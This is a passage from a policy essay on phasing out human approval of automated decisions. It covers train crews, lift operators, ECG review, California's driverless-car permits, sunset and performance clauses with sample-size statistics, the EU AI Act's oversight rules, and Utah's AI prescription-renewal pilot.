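Neither side has good data, so the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove what. Under the 2024 rule, a large railroad that wants one-person crews must submit a risk assessment and show that its plan is "as safe or safer" than a crew of two. If the FRA approves the plan, the railroad must report safety data every year. The safety test resembles a condition for ending the requirement, but a railroad would struggle to meet it with accident statistics. Suppose serious accidents happened once per million train-miles with two people aboard. A railroad would need about three million accident-free miles with one person to show, with 95% confidence, that its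 rate was no higher. It cannot run those miles without approval, and all the largest railroads now use at least two people on their main lines. Small railroads may continue one-person operations that began at least two years before the rule, but the FRA can learn little from them about freight trains nearly three miles long.

Unions and administrations of both parties have supported the rule. The Biden administration adopted it, and the engineers' union BLET thanked the Trump administration for defending it in court. Two small railroads, Georgia Central and First Coast, have since asked to move the conductor from the locomotive to a road vehicle that follows the train. In *Serious Concerns Raised as Two Short Lines Petition for One-Person Train Crews*, another union, SMART-TD, objects that the petitions do not define how close the conductor must stay to the train and that inspectors could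 hardly check the distance.

### Lift operators

Early lifts needed a skilled operator to control the speed, stop level with the floor and work the doors. Push-button lifts were available by about 1900, but many could answer only one call at a time, so they were useless in busy office buildings. Passengers also distrusted them.

Engineers solved the traffic problem after the Second World War. In 1950 Otis installed lifts without operators in a large office building in Dallas, and owners elsewhere followed over the next two decades. The economist James Bessen (2016) reviewed the 270 or so occupations in the 1950 US census and found that lift operator was the only one whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation.

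Lift operators had strong unions in some cities, and in September 1945 a strike by operators and other building staff paralysed much of New York's office district. But in most buildings, owners who bought automatic lifts could stop employing operators without a regulator's permission, and the strike gave them another reason to switch. A few old New York apartment buildings still have operators, mostly because residents like having them or have not replaced the lift.

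### Computer-read heart tracings and cervical smears

Computers have interpreted electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, since around 1960, and physicians still confirm the results. American cardiology bodies wrote in 2007 that all computer-based reports require a physician's review.

For much of that time, the review was clearly useful. Willems and colleagues (1991) compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on 1,220 ECGs whose correct diagnosis was known from other evidence. The median program was right 69.7% of the time and the median cardiologist 76.3%. Bogun and colleagues (2004) found 382 patients whom a program had wrongly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The physicians who ordered the tests corrected the mistake for about three-quarters of these patients but missed it for the other 92, and 39 patients received drugs they did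 not need.

Newer software may have weakened that reason. Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested an AI on heart recordings from 14,606 patients who had worn portable monitors. The AI missed a critical rhythm problem in 0.3% of patients, while trained technicians missed one in 4.4%, but the AI raised more than twice as many false alarms. The study compared the AI with the technicians who prepare reports for physicians, so it doesn't show that the physician's check has become useless. American physicians can also bill separately for interpreting an ECG, which gives them a modest financial reason to keep doing it.

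Laboratories stopped having people read some cervical smears. The strict US federal rules on reading smears followed press reports in 1987 that overworked laboratory staff had missed cancers. The rules cap the slides a person may read at 100 a day and require a second look at a share of those found normal. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved AutoPap, a machine that ranked slides by how likely they were to be abnormal. Laboratories could file up to 25% of slides, those ranked least likely to be abnormal, without anyone looking at them.

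People kept reading the rest. Their work shrank because of a different test, which detects the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. Since 2019, England has tested for the virus first, and staff examine cells only from the women who test positive. In this case, human readings declined because the task changed, not because the machine became good enough to take over the old one.

### Driverless cars in California

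California planned from the start for cars to operate without an attendant. A developer applies to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for up to three permits, and each further reduces the role of the person at the wheel.

| Permit | Who is in control | What the developer must provide | What it has had to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing with a safety driver | The software, with a trained driver ready to take over | Proof of insurance, driver training, and tests under controlled conditions | Collisions, within 10 days; a yearly count of disengagements, when the driver takes over or the software gives up |
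| Testing without a driver | The software, with a remote operator in contact | The roads and conditions the car can handle, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, and notice to local authorities | The same |
| Deployment | The software, for public use | Test results, including collisions; a data recorder; and a car that will not drive itself outside its approved conditions | Safety defects |

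To charge passengers for rides, the company also needs permits from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

Safety drivers monitor the car and can intervene, but they do not approve each turn. A disengagement is like an override, and the yearly count of disengagements has the same weaknesses as an override rate, because a developer can lower it by testing on easy roads or by telling drivers to intervene less. In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the count with more detailed reports, for example on cars that get stuck in traffic. It also proposed a minimum test mileage before each step.

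None of the permits originally depended on a crash rate below that of human drivers. A condition based on deaths would have been almost impossible to meet. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it killed people no more often than American drivers do. Injuries are common enough to measure sooner. Researchers at Waymo, the largest operator, found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 than human drivers would have had. The best evidence for removing the driver therefore came from a company studying its own cars, after they had been carrying passengers without a driver for years.

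It is therefore important that regulators can restore the requirement for a human attendant. On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so the old requirement applied to it again. It never regained the other two permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

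The three-permit system remains in place in 2026, and Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which gives the DMV another source of evidence independent of the company.

Removing the human operator has been more contentious for trucks than for taxis. In 2023 and 2024, California legislators passed bills, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required a human safety operator in heavy autonomous trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. No comparable group defended safety drivers in taxis, since the companies that employed them were trying to remove them.

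### Errors caught or wages paid

| Requirement | First reason | Main defenders | How long it outlived that reason | What ended or kept it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker ahead of road vehicles | Heavy steam engines among horses | No organised group of walkers | Two or three years for light cars; unclear for heavy vehicles | Parliament exempted light vehicles |
| Firemen on US diesels | Tending the boiler | The firemen's union | 48 years from the 1937 agreement | Arbitration removed most jobs and attrition the rest |
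| Two-person train crew | Backup against human error and in emergencies | Rail unions and, since 2022, the FRA | Unknown | Courts let the FRA act without accident statistics |
| Lift operators | Controlling the car and doors | Unions and wary passengers | Decades in quiet buildings, a few years in busy ones | Owners bought automatic lifts |
| Physicians confirming ECGs | Errors by the programs | Cardiology bodies | Not clearly at all | Errors, professional guidance and fees |
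| People reading every cervical smear | Finding abnormal cells | Laboratory professionals | Not clearly at all | A regulator released up to 25% of slides; a new test cut the rest |
| Safety drivers in California | Faults in new software | Unions, for trucks | Not clearly at all for taxis | Permits in stages, with suspension as a way back |

A requirement may last because the person still catches errors, or because someone earns a living from it. The firemen fit the second explanation best. Neutral boards repeatedly rejected the argument that firemen were needed for safety, and the requirement ended faster in Canada, where the union had no allies, than in the United States.

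Even there the evidence is poor. The 1963 award could have been a good experiment, because thousands of crews lost their fireman while others kept theirs. But the union chose which crews kept one, and was supposed to pick those with the greatest danger or workload. Those crews might have had more accidents with a fireman than other crews had without one. Comparing accident rates before and after 1963 is also unreliable, since traffic, track and equipment changed too. If the arbitrators had picked some of the crews at random, the board in 1970 would have had much better evidence than two rival sets of charts.

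The train crew rule is even harder to explain, because union members have both jobs to protect and first-hand knowledge of the dangers, and either would give them a reason to defend it. The FRA's accident form adds to the difficulty because it records how many people were on the train but not how many were in the controlling cab. With ECGs, the same physicians catch the errors and collect the fee. A health system could separate the two motives by paying physicians the same amount whether or not they reviewed the tracing, then seeing which tracings they still wanted to check.

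Workers' dependence on their wages is clearly not enough to keep a requirement in place. Lift operators depended on their wages as much as firemen did, and had shown that they could shut down a business district, but they lost because owners could act without their agreement. The firemen had a national agreement that the railroads could not change alone. The walker's duty stayed in the law for decades though no organised group of walkers defended it, probably because few people had much to gain from repeal until light cars arrived. So who has to agree before a requirement can end seems to matter more than who benefits from it.

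In several cases, something cheaper also replaced the attendant and did part of the job. Yard engines got dead-man controls, lifts got safer doors and emergency telephones, and driverless cars got remote staff. Boards and regulators often required the substitute before the attendant could be removed. Later safety records are therefore hard to interpret, because they don't show what would have happened if the attendant had left without a substitute.

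### Useful attendants are easy to forget

These well-known cases overrepresent requirements that lasted too long. The red flag is famous because it looks ridiculous, and the diesel fireman because the dispute over the job kept threatening to stop the country's trains. Attendants who prevent accidents for 50 years get little attention, and an airliner's second pilot rarely appears in lists of outdated jobs.

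Removing an attendant too early is also harder to notice than keeping one too long. If accidents rise from three a year to four, hardly anyone will notice. Arguments about crew size usually start only after a disaster like Lac-Mégantic, and even then people disagree about whether a second person would have helped.

A better study would start with every attendant requirement in force in one place in a given year, such as 1950, including any now forgotten. It would record which ones ended, who had to agree to end them, and how the number of accidents changed afterwards. Until someone does that, these cases can show how a requirement becomes entrenched, but not how often this happens.

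## Writing expiry dates, review clauses and performance conditions

American railroads could not change the firemen's agreement on their own, so it stayed in force unless they won the argument against the union for ending it. Whoever drafts an approval requirement can state what happens if nobody acts, and so decide in advance which side will have to argue for a change.

### Four provisions and their defaults

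Suppose a new law requires a clerk to approve every claim that an insurer's software settles. The legislature could attach a **sunset clause** that ends the rule on 31 December 2029. Before that date, someone should collect evidence on the software errors that clerks catch. The legislature then votes to renew or change the rule. If it doesn't vote, the rule ends, even if the software still performs poorly.

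A **review clause** could require a regulator to assess the rule by the same date. The regulator collects the same evidence and publishes a report, but the rule stays in force until someone with the power to amend it does so, whatever the report concludes and even if the regulator never publishes one.

A **performance condition** relaxes the approval rule when the software achieves a set result, such as an error rate below 0.5%, instead of on a set date. Someone tests the software, and the regulator confirms the result before the rule relaxes. If nobody runs the test, clerks must keep approving the outputs. After the rule relaxes, the software could get worse without anyone noticing if testing stops, so the clause should treat missing results as a failure.

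A **temporary waiver** leaves the general rule in place and exempts one company for a set period, usually in return for data. When the waiver expires, the company has to follow the rule again. Utah gave Doctronic such a waiver.

| Provision | If nobody acts | Who has to make the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunset clause | The requirement ends | Those who want to keep it |
| Review clause | The requirement continues | Those who want to end it |
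| Performance condition | The requirement continues; once relaxed, it stays relaxed unless missing results bring it back | The company, until the rule relaxes; then whoever suspects a problem |
| Temporary waiver | The requirement returns | The company with the waiver |

The default matters most when the evidence is poor, because neither side can prove its case. A sunset clause is reasonable for small insurance claims, where the insurer can correct most mistakes later, but bad for prescriptions that could kill someone, because a busy legislature could let the protection lapse by accident. Even when the reason for requiring approval is permanent, a review clause can require an authority to check whether reviewers are doing their job.

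The drafter should also state which rules apply after the expiry date. The two-year award on locomotive firemen did not settle this, and the union and the railroads went to court. The period must also be long enough to collect and analyse the results. A clinic that checks 50 cases a month needs a year to check 600, so a 12-month waiver would expire before anyone had analysed them.

### Whether expiry dates lead to reassessment

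Sunset clauses are common in American law. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, notes that a significant portion of Congress's work consists of statutes that expire unless it reauthorises them. Gersen favours temporary statutes for newly recognised risks, and many uses of AI pose such risks.

*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars* (Fagan and Faure, 2012) replies that this argument is compelling for tax law but that Kysar applies it too broadly. However, approval requirements may resemble tax breaks in that both have beneficiaries with a reason to lobby for every renewal.

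The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 shows that an expiry date can force a vote without giving legislators the evidence they need to decide. Congress put end dates on several surveillance powers so that it would have to vote on them again, and in 2006 it made most of them permanent. It kept extending another, the power to demand business records, until Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Because of this leak, Congress ended the bulk collection when the power next came up for renewal, in 2015.

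American states have used sunset laws more widely. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, which closes state agencies unless the legislature renews them. About 35 states copied it within a few years, and about a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt's summary of a 2025 study, reports that sunsets on agencies were associated with the most consistent economic gains, though the gains varied a lot between states. Sunsets on individual rules, which are closer to an approval requirement, helped only where legislators actually scrutinised the rules and a rule lapsed unless they acted; elsewhere, the expiry dates became "symbolic deadlines".

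States chose whether to adopt these laws, so other differences between the states may explain some of the gains. Economic growth is also only indirect evidence that anyone reassessed a rule. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) points out that more direct evidence is scarce. There seems to be no good count of how often legislatures renew rules without examining them.

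A renewal vote may also be poor evidence that the rule is useful. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary one ended. If the only alternative to the clerks is no check, legislators who think the clerks are useless may still vote to keep them. A clause that replaces approval with a monthly sample gives them a less alarming alternative.

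The other remedy is to require an evaluation well before the vote. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny*, which examines emergency laws from the COVID-19 pandemic, identifies such reviews as central to whether sunset clauses work.

Temporary waivers can produce better evidence, because the authority can compare companies with and without them. But *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) finds that poor design often limits what these experiments can show. If a company with a waiver serves only healthy volunteers, its low complication rate is weak evidence for exempting everyone. The authority could avoid this by choosing at random which clinics or cases the waiver covers.

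Comparing results before and after a rule expires has a different weakness, because temporary laws can keep affecting behaviour after they end, as *After the sunset* shows. An insurer that has already hired clerks and built review software might keep using them for a while, which would make it look as if the rule had never mattered.

Temporary rules also make planning harder. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), Ranchordás suggests that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society. That argument is persuasive for AI because a rule based on this year's error rates may soon be out of date.

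### How many correct cases are enough

A performance condition needs a number. For the insurer, an error rate below 0.5% is reasonable, because the clerks stop being worth their cost when the rate falls to about 0.83%, or at a higher rate if they catch fewer errors.

If the software's true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

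*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is the 95% upper limit on the error rate. Showing a rate below 0.5% takes about 600 cases without an error (598 exactly), or about 950 cases if there is one error.

Demanding a perfect run makes the test less reliable, though it may seem strict and safe. Each row of the next table gives the same assurance that the error rate is below 0.5%. The last two columns show how often good software would pass.

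| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.25% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 598 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 32% | 76% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 39% | 87% |
| 5 | 2,100 | 57% | 98% |

With the smallest test, software that makes a fifth of the permitted errors still fails almost half the time. A developer who knew this would have less reason to invest in accuracy. The insurer can afford the largest test, since having three people check each of 2,100 claims at $8 per check costs about $50,000, and ending approval would save $7.4 million a year. A hospital department with 40 cases a month would need more than four years to collect that many, so it may have to pool its results with other hospitals that use the same system.

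The authority also has to limit the number of attempts. Software with an error rate of exactly 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing any one test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The insurer should register each test before it starts and report all the results.

### Why a clean count can mislead

The formula assumes that the checker catches every error. If the checker catches only a share *d* of them, the upper limit is about 3/(*n·d*) instead of 3/*n*. If the checker catches 60% of errors, 600 apparently clean cases show only that the error rate is below about 0.83%. If the checker catches 10%, the rate could be as high as about 5%. An insurer that counted its own clerks' overrides as the software's errors could therefore lower the measured error rate by employing clerks who catch fewer errors. Checkers should work without seeing the software's answer, and the authority should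 test them with seeded errors.

**Easy cases** can make up most of a test sample. If a tenth of claims are complicated, a random sample of 600 contains about 60 of them. Even if the software gets all 60 right, its error rate on complicated claims could be almost 5%. The insurer should test complicated claims separately and keep clerks reviewing them if the software fails that test. The regulator should draw the sample so that the insurer can't leave out difficult claims.

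The cases also have to be independent. Suppose the 600 claims come from 20 garages, and the software handles each garage's invoices either all correctly or all wrongly. The insurer then has 20 pieces of evidence instead of 600, and the upper limit is about 14%.

A model update can make the count irrelevant, because six hundred correct results from one version are evidence about that version only. If a developer releases a new version every month and someone checks 100 cases from each, no version gets an upper limit on its error rate below about 3%. Adding the months together would work only if the updates did not affect the errors, which is what the checks are meant to establish.

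This method does not work for rare severe harms. To rule out a one-in-a-million disaster, the insurer would need three years of claims without one, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

Testing known dangers directly can help. Suppose one prescription renewal in 1,000 involves a dangerous drug interaction. If testers construct 600 such cases and the software stops all of them, it probably misses fewer than 0.5% of these interactions, so fewer than 5 renewals in a million would involve a missed interaction. But the calculation holds only if the constructed cases are as hard as real ones, and it leaves out dangers that nobody thought to test. If an unknown failure could do irreversible harm on a large scale, passing such a test shouldn't be enough to end human approval.

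### Who decides, and what brings approval back

The insurer has $7.4 million a year at stake, so it shouldn't decide whether it has met the condition. A regulator is more independent, but its officials risk blame if they end the approval requirement and risk little if they delay. One solution is for independent assessors to measure the result, and for the regulator to have a deadline to accept it or explain publicly why not.

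The company usually holds the data. It should have to keep the software's original outputs as well as the final decisions, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the software or a clerk made a mistake. The regulator needs direct access to all the records, since a company that chooses which ones to send can pick those that support the result it wants.

After the approval requirement ends, the authority needs a trigger for restoring it. Suppose assessors check 1,000 random claims, and human approval returns if they find ten or more errors. Software with an error rate of 0.5% would set off this trigger by chance about 3% of the time. If the rate rose to 2%, the check would almost certainly detect it. If it rose to only 1%, a single check would detect it 54% of the time, and at least one of three checks would detect it about 90% of the time.

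Checking often is worth the money. If the error rate jumped from 0.5% to 2% just after a quarterly check, the software would make about 3,750 extra mistakes before the next check, at a cost of $7.5 million. Monthly checks would cut that loss to about $2.5 million and would cost $96,000 a year with one assessor per claim.

Restoring approval also requires people who can do it. Reviewing all the insurer's claims takes about 95 full-time clerks, who will have found other jobs. The insurer could keep a smaller trained team and let claims wait while it hires more, but it should tell customers about the delay. If waiting would do serious harm, as with some medicines, the organisation needs a standby arrangement before it ends approval.

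When the developer changes the model, the safest course is to run the new version alongside the old one, without letting its outputs take effect, until it has passed the test. The insurer receives 2,100 claims in less than a day, so this would hardly delay an update. Minor changes could instead go through a quicker comparison on stored cases, provided the developer never sees those cases and the assessors replace them regularly. An insurer that rents its model also needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce changes.

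### What the EU AI Act does

The EU AI Act contains versions of several of these provisions, but none can by itself end the Act's human oversight duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, shows that Article 14 still has no expiry date or performance condition. The article requires oversight that is "commensurate with the risks", so the developer of a safer system may be able to justify lighter oversight, but not removing it entirely.

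Article 9 of the EU AI Act already requires developers to test high-risk systems against thresholds they set beforehand. Legislators could turn these thresholds into a performance condition, but currently a system that passes still needs the same oversight.

The only general way to end the oversight requirement is for the Commission to remove a use from Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It may do this if the systems no longer pose significant risks and the removal doesn't reduce the overall level of protection. Removal ends all the duties for high-risk systems, including those on data quality and record-keeping, so the Commission can't use it to end oversight alone. The test for removal is also hard to apply to a system that is safe partly because people oversee it.

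Article 112 of the EU AI Act is a review clause. The Commission must assess the list in Annex III every year and evaluate other parts of the Act at longer intervals, but the Act stays in force whatever the Commission finds. In the evaluation due in 2028, the Commission must consider whether to extend the areas covered by Annex III or add new ones, but it does not have to consider removing any.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first annual assessment, appeared in May and found too little practical experience for a fuller evaluation because the rules for high-risk systems had not yet started to apply. Its conclusions propose no removals. The Commission also searched 3,791 reported AI incidents for gaps in the law. Incident reports can reveal new dangers but can't show that a use has become safe, because nobody counts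 the cases without incidents. The next assessment is due in 2026.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting them six months after it confirmed that technical standards and other support were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Niestadt (2026) reports in the briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* that industry was divided. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the start tied to the standards, while the technology association CCIA Europe wanted fixed dates. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has fixed dates.

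| Date | What happens under the amended Act |
| --- | --- |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including human oversight, start for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties start for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices; the Commission's evaluation of the Annex III areas is due |
| 2 August 2029 | The Commission's first report on the whole Act is due, then one every four years |
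| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems that public authorities already use must comply |
| 2 August 2031 | The Commission's assessment of enforcement is due |

Because the amendments postponed the duties but not the evaluations, the 2028 evaluation will be based on at most eight months of experience with Annex III uses instead of two years. Existing private systems don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. This exemption gives companies a reason to leave old software unchanged and will further reduce the evidence.

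The Commission's power to amend Annex III resembles a sunset clause, except that it continues by default. It lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on the power before each renewal, but nobody has to vote. Quandt's findings suggest such deadlines achieve little.

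### A model clause

The following clause is for the insurer's claims, where errors cost money and the insurer can usually correct them.

> (1) An insurer's software may not settle or refuse a claim until a named employee has approved the result. This rule is meant to catch errors. (2) The regulator shall lift rule 1 for one type of claim and one version of the software if independent assessors find no more than five errors in 2,100 results that the regulator has drawn at random. Assessors may test each version only once. (3) The regulator shall publish its decision within 60 days of a passing report. If it misses the deadline, the insurer may check every result within two working days of its release instead of approving it beforehand. (4) Rule 1 returns if assessors find ten or more errors in a monthly random sample of 1,000 results, if their report is more than 14 days late, or if the regulator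 orders it after a serious error. The software must then hold its results until an employee approves them. (5) A new version needs its own test unless the regulator has listed the change in advance as minor. (6) The insurer shall keep every result and final decision for five years and give the regulator direct access to them. (7) Rule 1 expires on 31 December 2031 unless the legislature renews it. The regulator shall publish an evaluation by 30 June 2031. If rule 1 expires, the monthly checks continue, and the regulator may suspend software that fails them.

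Rule 1 states its purpose so that a later official can tell what evidence would count against the rule. Oregon's policy lists accuracy and accountability together, so its managers have to guess what would count against theirs.

Rule 2 sets the performance condition. It covers one type of claim at a time, so good results on simple claims can't end human approval for complicated ones. The limit of one test per version stops the insurer from retesting until the system passes by chance. The insurer could still make a trivial change and call it a new version, so the regulator should refuse a retest unless the developer can show what it has improved.

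The deadline in rule 3 discourages a cautious regulator from delaying. If it passes without a decision, the insurer moves only one step, to checking every result afterwards, because the regulator may have had a good reason to hesitate. For a drug with irreversible side effects, human approval should continue until the regulator decides.

Under rule 4, a missing report has the same effect as a bad one, so the insurer can't avoid clerk review by failing to measure performance. Rule 5 prevents one version's record from clearing another. The rule works only if the list of minor changes is short, since a developer will want to call every change minor. The records in rule 6 must be kept long enough for the 2031 evaluation to compare several versions.

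Rule 7 is the riskiest part because it could release software that has failed every test. The monthly checks limit that danger, and with them in place legislators would choose between approval and sampling instead of between approval and no checks. A legislature that often misses deadlines should replace the expiry date with a duty to vote.

The clause gives a $50 error the same weight as a $50,000 error, so the insurer should keep requiring human approval for very large claims regardless of the test results. A court that requires a judge's decision for reasons other than accuracy should leave out rules 2 to 5 and the expiry date. It would still need the records and a regular review of whether judges read the cases before they sign.

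## Withdrawing clinicians' approval in stages: prescriptions and cancer screening

The Doctronic pilot in Utah withdraws physicians' approval in stages under a temporary waiver. Researchers in Sweden tested breast screening with fewer human checks in a randomised trial. Utah has mostly measured how often physicians agree with the software, whereas the Swedish researchers also waited two years to see which cancers the screening had missed.

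### Utah's three phases

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, a physician approves each prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the software has sent it. In phase three, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Even if no errors were found, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.2% after 250 patients and 0.24% after 1,250, by the 3/*n* rule.

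Two other accounts give different numbers, and the signed text supports neither. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* says physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in phase two.

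The first version has since become roughly true, because the state amended the agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is better because 250 good renewals of blood pressure tablets are weak evidence about renewals of blood thinners. The agreement's drug list has about nine classes. If the groups follow those classes, physicians will approve at least 2,250 renewals before the last group advances.

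Counting prescriptions instead of patients weakens the test a little. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the software overlooks a patient's kidney disease, it may make the same mistake on each of that patient's renewals.

The agreement also sets no numeric thresholds for its benchmarks. The phase one benchmarks are the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The office now describes its pilots as having numeric agreement rates and says that a missed benchmark "stops the advance", but the Doctronic agreement contains no such rates. The office can therefore consider how serious each disagreement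 was, but nobody outside it can tell in advance what result would keep physicians in place.

Doctronic supported its application with a study that its founders co-wrote. In 500 urgent-care video visits, the software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new complaint differs from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug, so the study is only a modest reason to trust the software's renewals.

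### If the state does nothing, the physician returns

A standing Utah law requires a human prescriber. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) lets the AI office and the relevant regulator waive such a rule for one company for up to 12 months. Either the office or Doctronic can end their agreement at any time, and when it ends, the requirement applies again.

The waiver covers only state enforcement. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene. A permanent change would therefore also depend on federal regulators, who could change their minds.

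The waiver's 12 months began when the last party signed, on 24 October 2025, but the service didn't start until January 2026, more than two months later. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months. The legislature amended the statute in 2026 to allow two, so the pilot could run until October 2028. By then Utah would have to change the permanent rule or go back to human prescribers.

This default protects patients from an official who forgets about the pilot, but it could also interrupt their treatment. Someone with a 90-day renewal would have up to three months to find a clinician, and someone with a 30-day renewal would have at most one month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. A waiver for a service that people depend on should require the company to arrange care for its patients before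 the service closes.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of all the cases where the AI had recommended it.

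The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician without recommending renewal. Physicians thought it was right to do so in 69% of these cases and too cautious in 31%.

| Result | Cases per 1,000 requests |
| --- | --- |
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
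| AI escalated the case, physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated the case, physician thought it too cautious | 87 |

The AI may have been right in some of the 22 cases, because a blood test that a physician asks for may come back normal. It may also have been wrong in some of the 655, because the physicians judged each renewal only on the information that the AI had gathered.

Fierce Healthcare also describes the sample as small. If it included 200 recommended renewals, the 97% figure would be consistent with a long-run rate of about 94% to 99%.

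### Why a second look at disagreements raises the score

The second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could raise the 91% agreement rate but not lower it. Even if each physician would independently approve only half of the AI's renewals, at least one of the two would approve 75% of them.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of what a fairer test would have found. If a second physician, exactly as strict as the first, had read every recommended renewal, each physician would have approved 91% of them, and 97% would have been approved by at least one. Both would then have approved 91% + 91% − 97% = 85%. The approval rate for the same renewals would be 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on how the state counted disagreement between physicians.

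The Marginal Revolution blog post *Doc in a Box* (2026) calls the results "very reasonable" and gives only the 97% figure for renewals. It does specify "at least one of two physicians", which is a looser standard than one physician's approval, but readers could easily take it for a stricter one.

On the same assumption, the two physicians would disagree with each other about 12% of the time. This fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board in which officials reported that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from it whether the AI or the physicians made more mistakes, and we learn little about cases in which both were wrong.

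The physicians had other reasons to agree. They were judging a recommendation they had already seen, and radiologists in the mammography experiment often followed wrong suggestions shown to them. They also worked for Doctronic, which will need less of their time if the pilot advances. Company physicians may still be careful, and some did object, but an authority shouldn't rely on people whose employer benefits from their agreement.

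A blind second review by outside physicians, covering approved renewals as well as disputed ones, would be a better test.

The AI may also become less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. Releasing only the 87 overcautious escalations per 1,000 would get patients their medicine faster at little risk, but a looser threshold would probably also release some of the 193 cases that the physicians wanted a person to decide, so the new version would need its own test. State officials wrote that they welcomed the caution and "aren't rushing" to reduce it.

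### The medical board's call for suspension

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Board signed a letter on 20 April 2026 asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after it took effect, and worried that the AI would renew prescriptions without a clinician's judgment.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials answered that a physician still approved every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

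This was a fair reason not to stop phase one, but it didn't address the board's main worry about what would happen once physicians no longer approved renewals in advance. The officials wrote that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before phase two. Without a pass mark, the board had to trust the officials to judge whether it had.

Other critics focused on the later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for errors that injure patients, according to TechTarget. Mello also warned that a vendor may make large changes to a system after its adoption, with less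 scrutiny than the system faced at the start. Pavelle already hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe.

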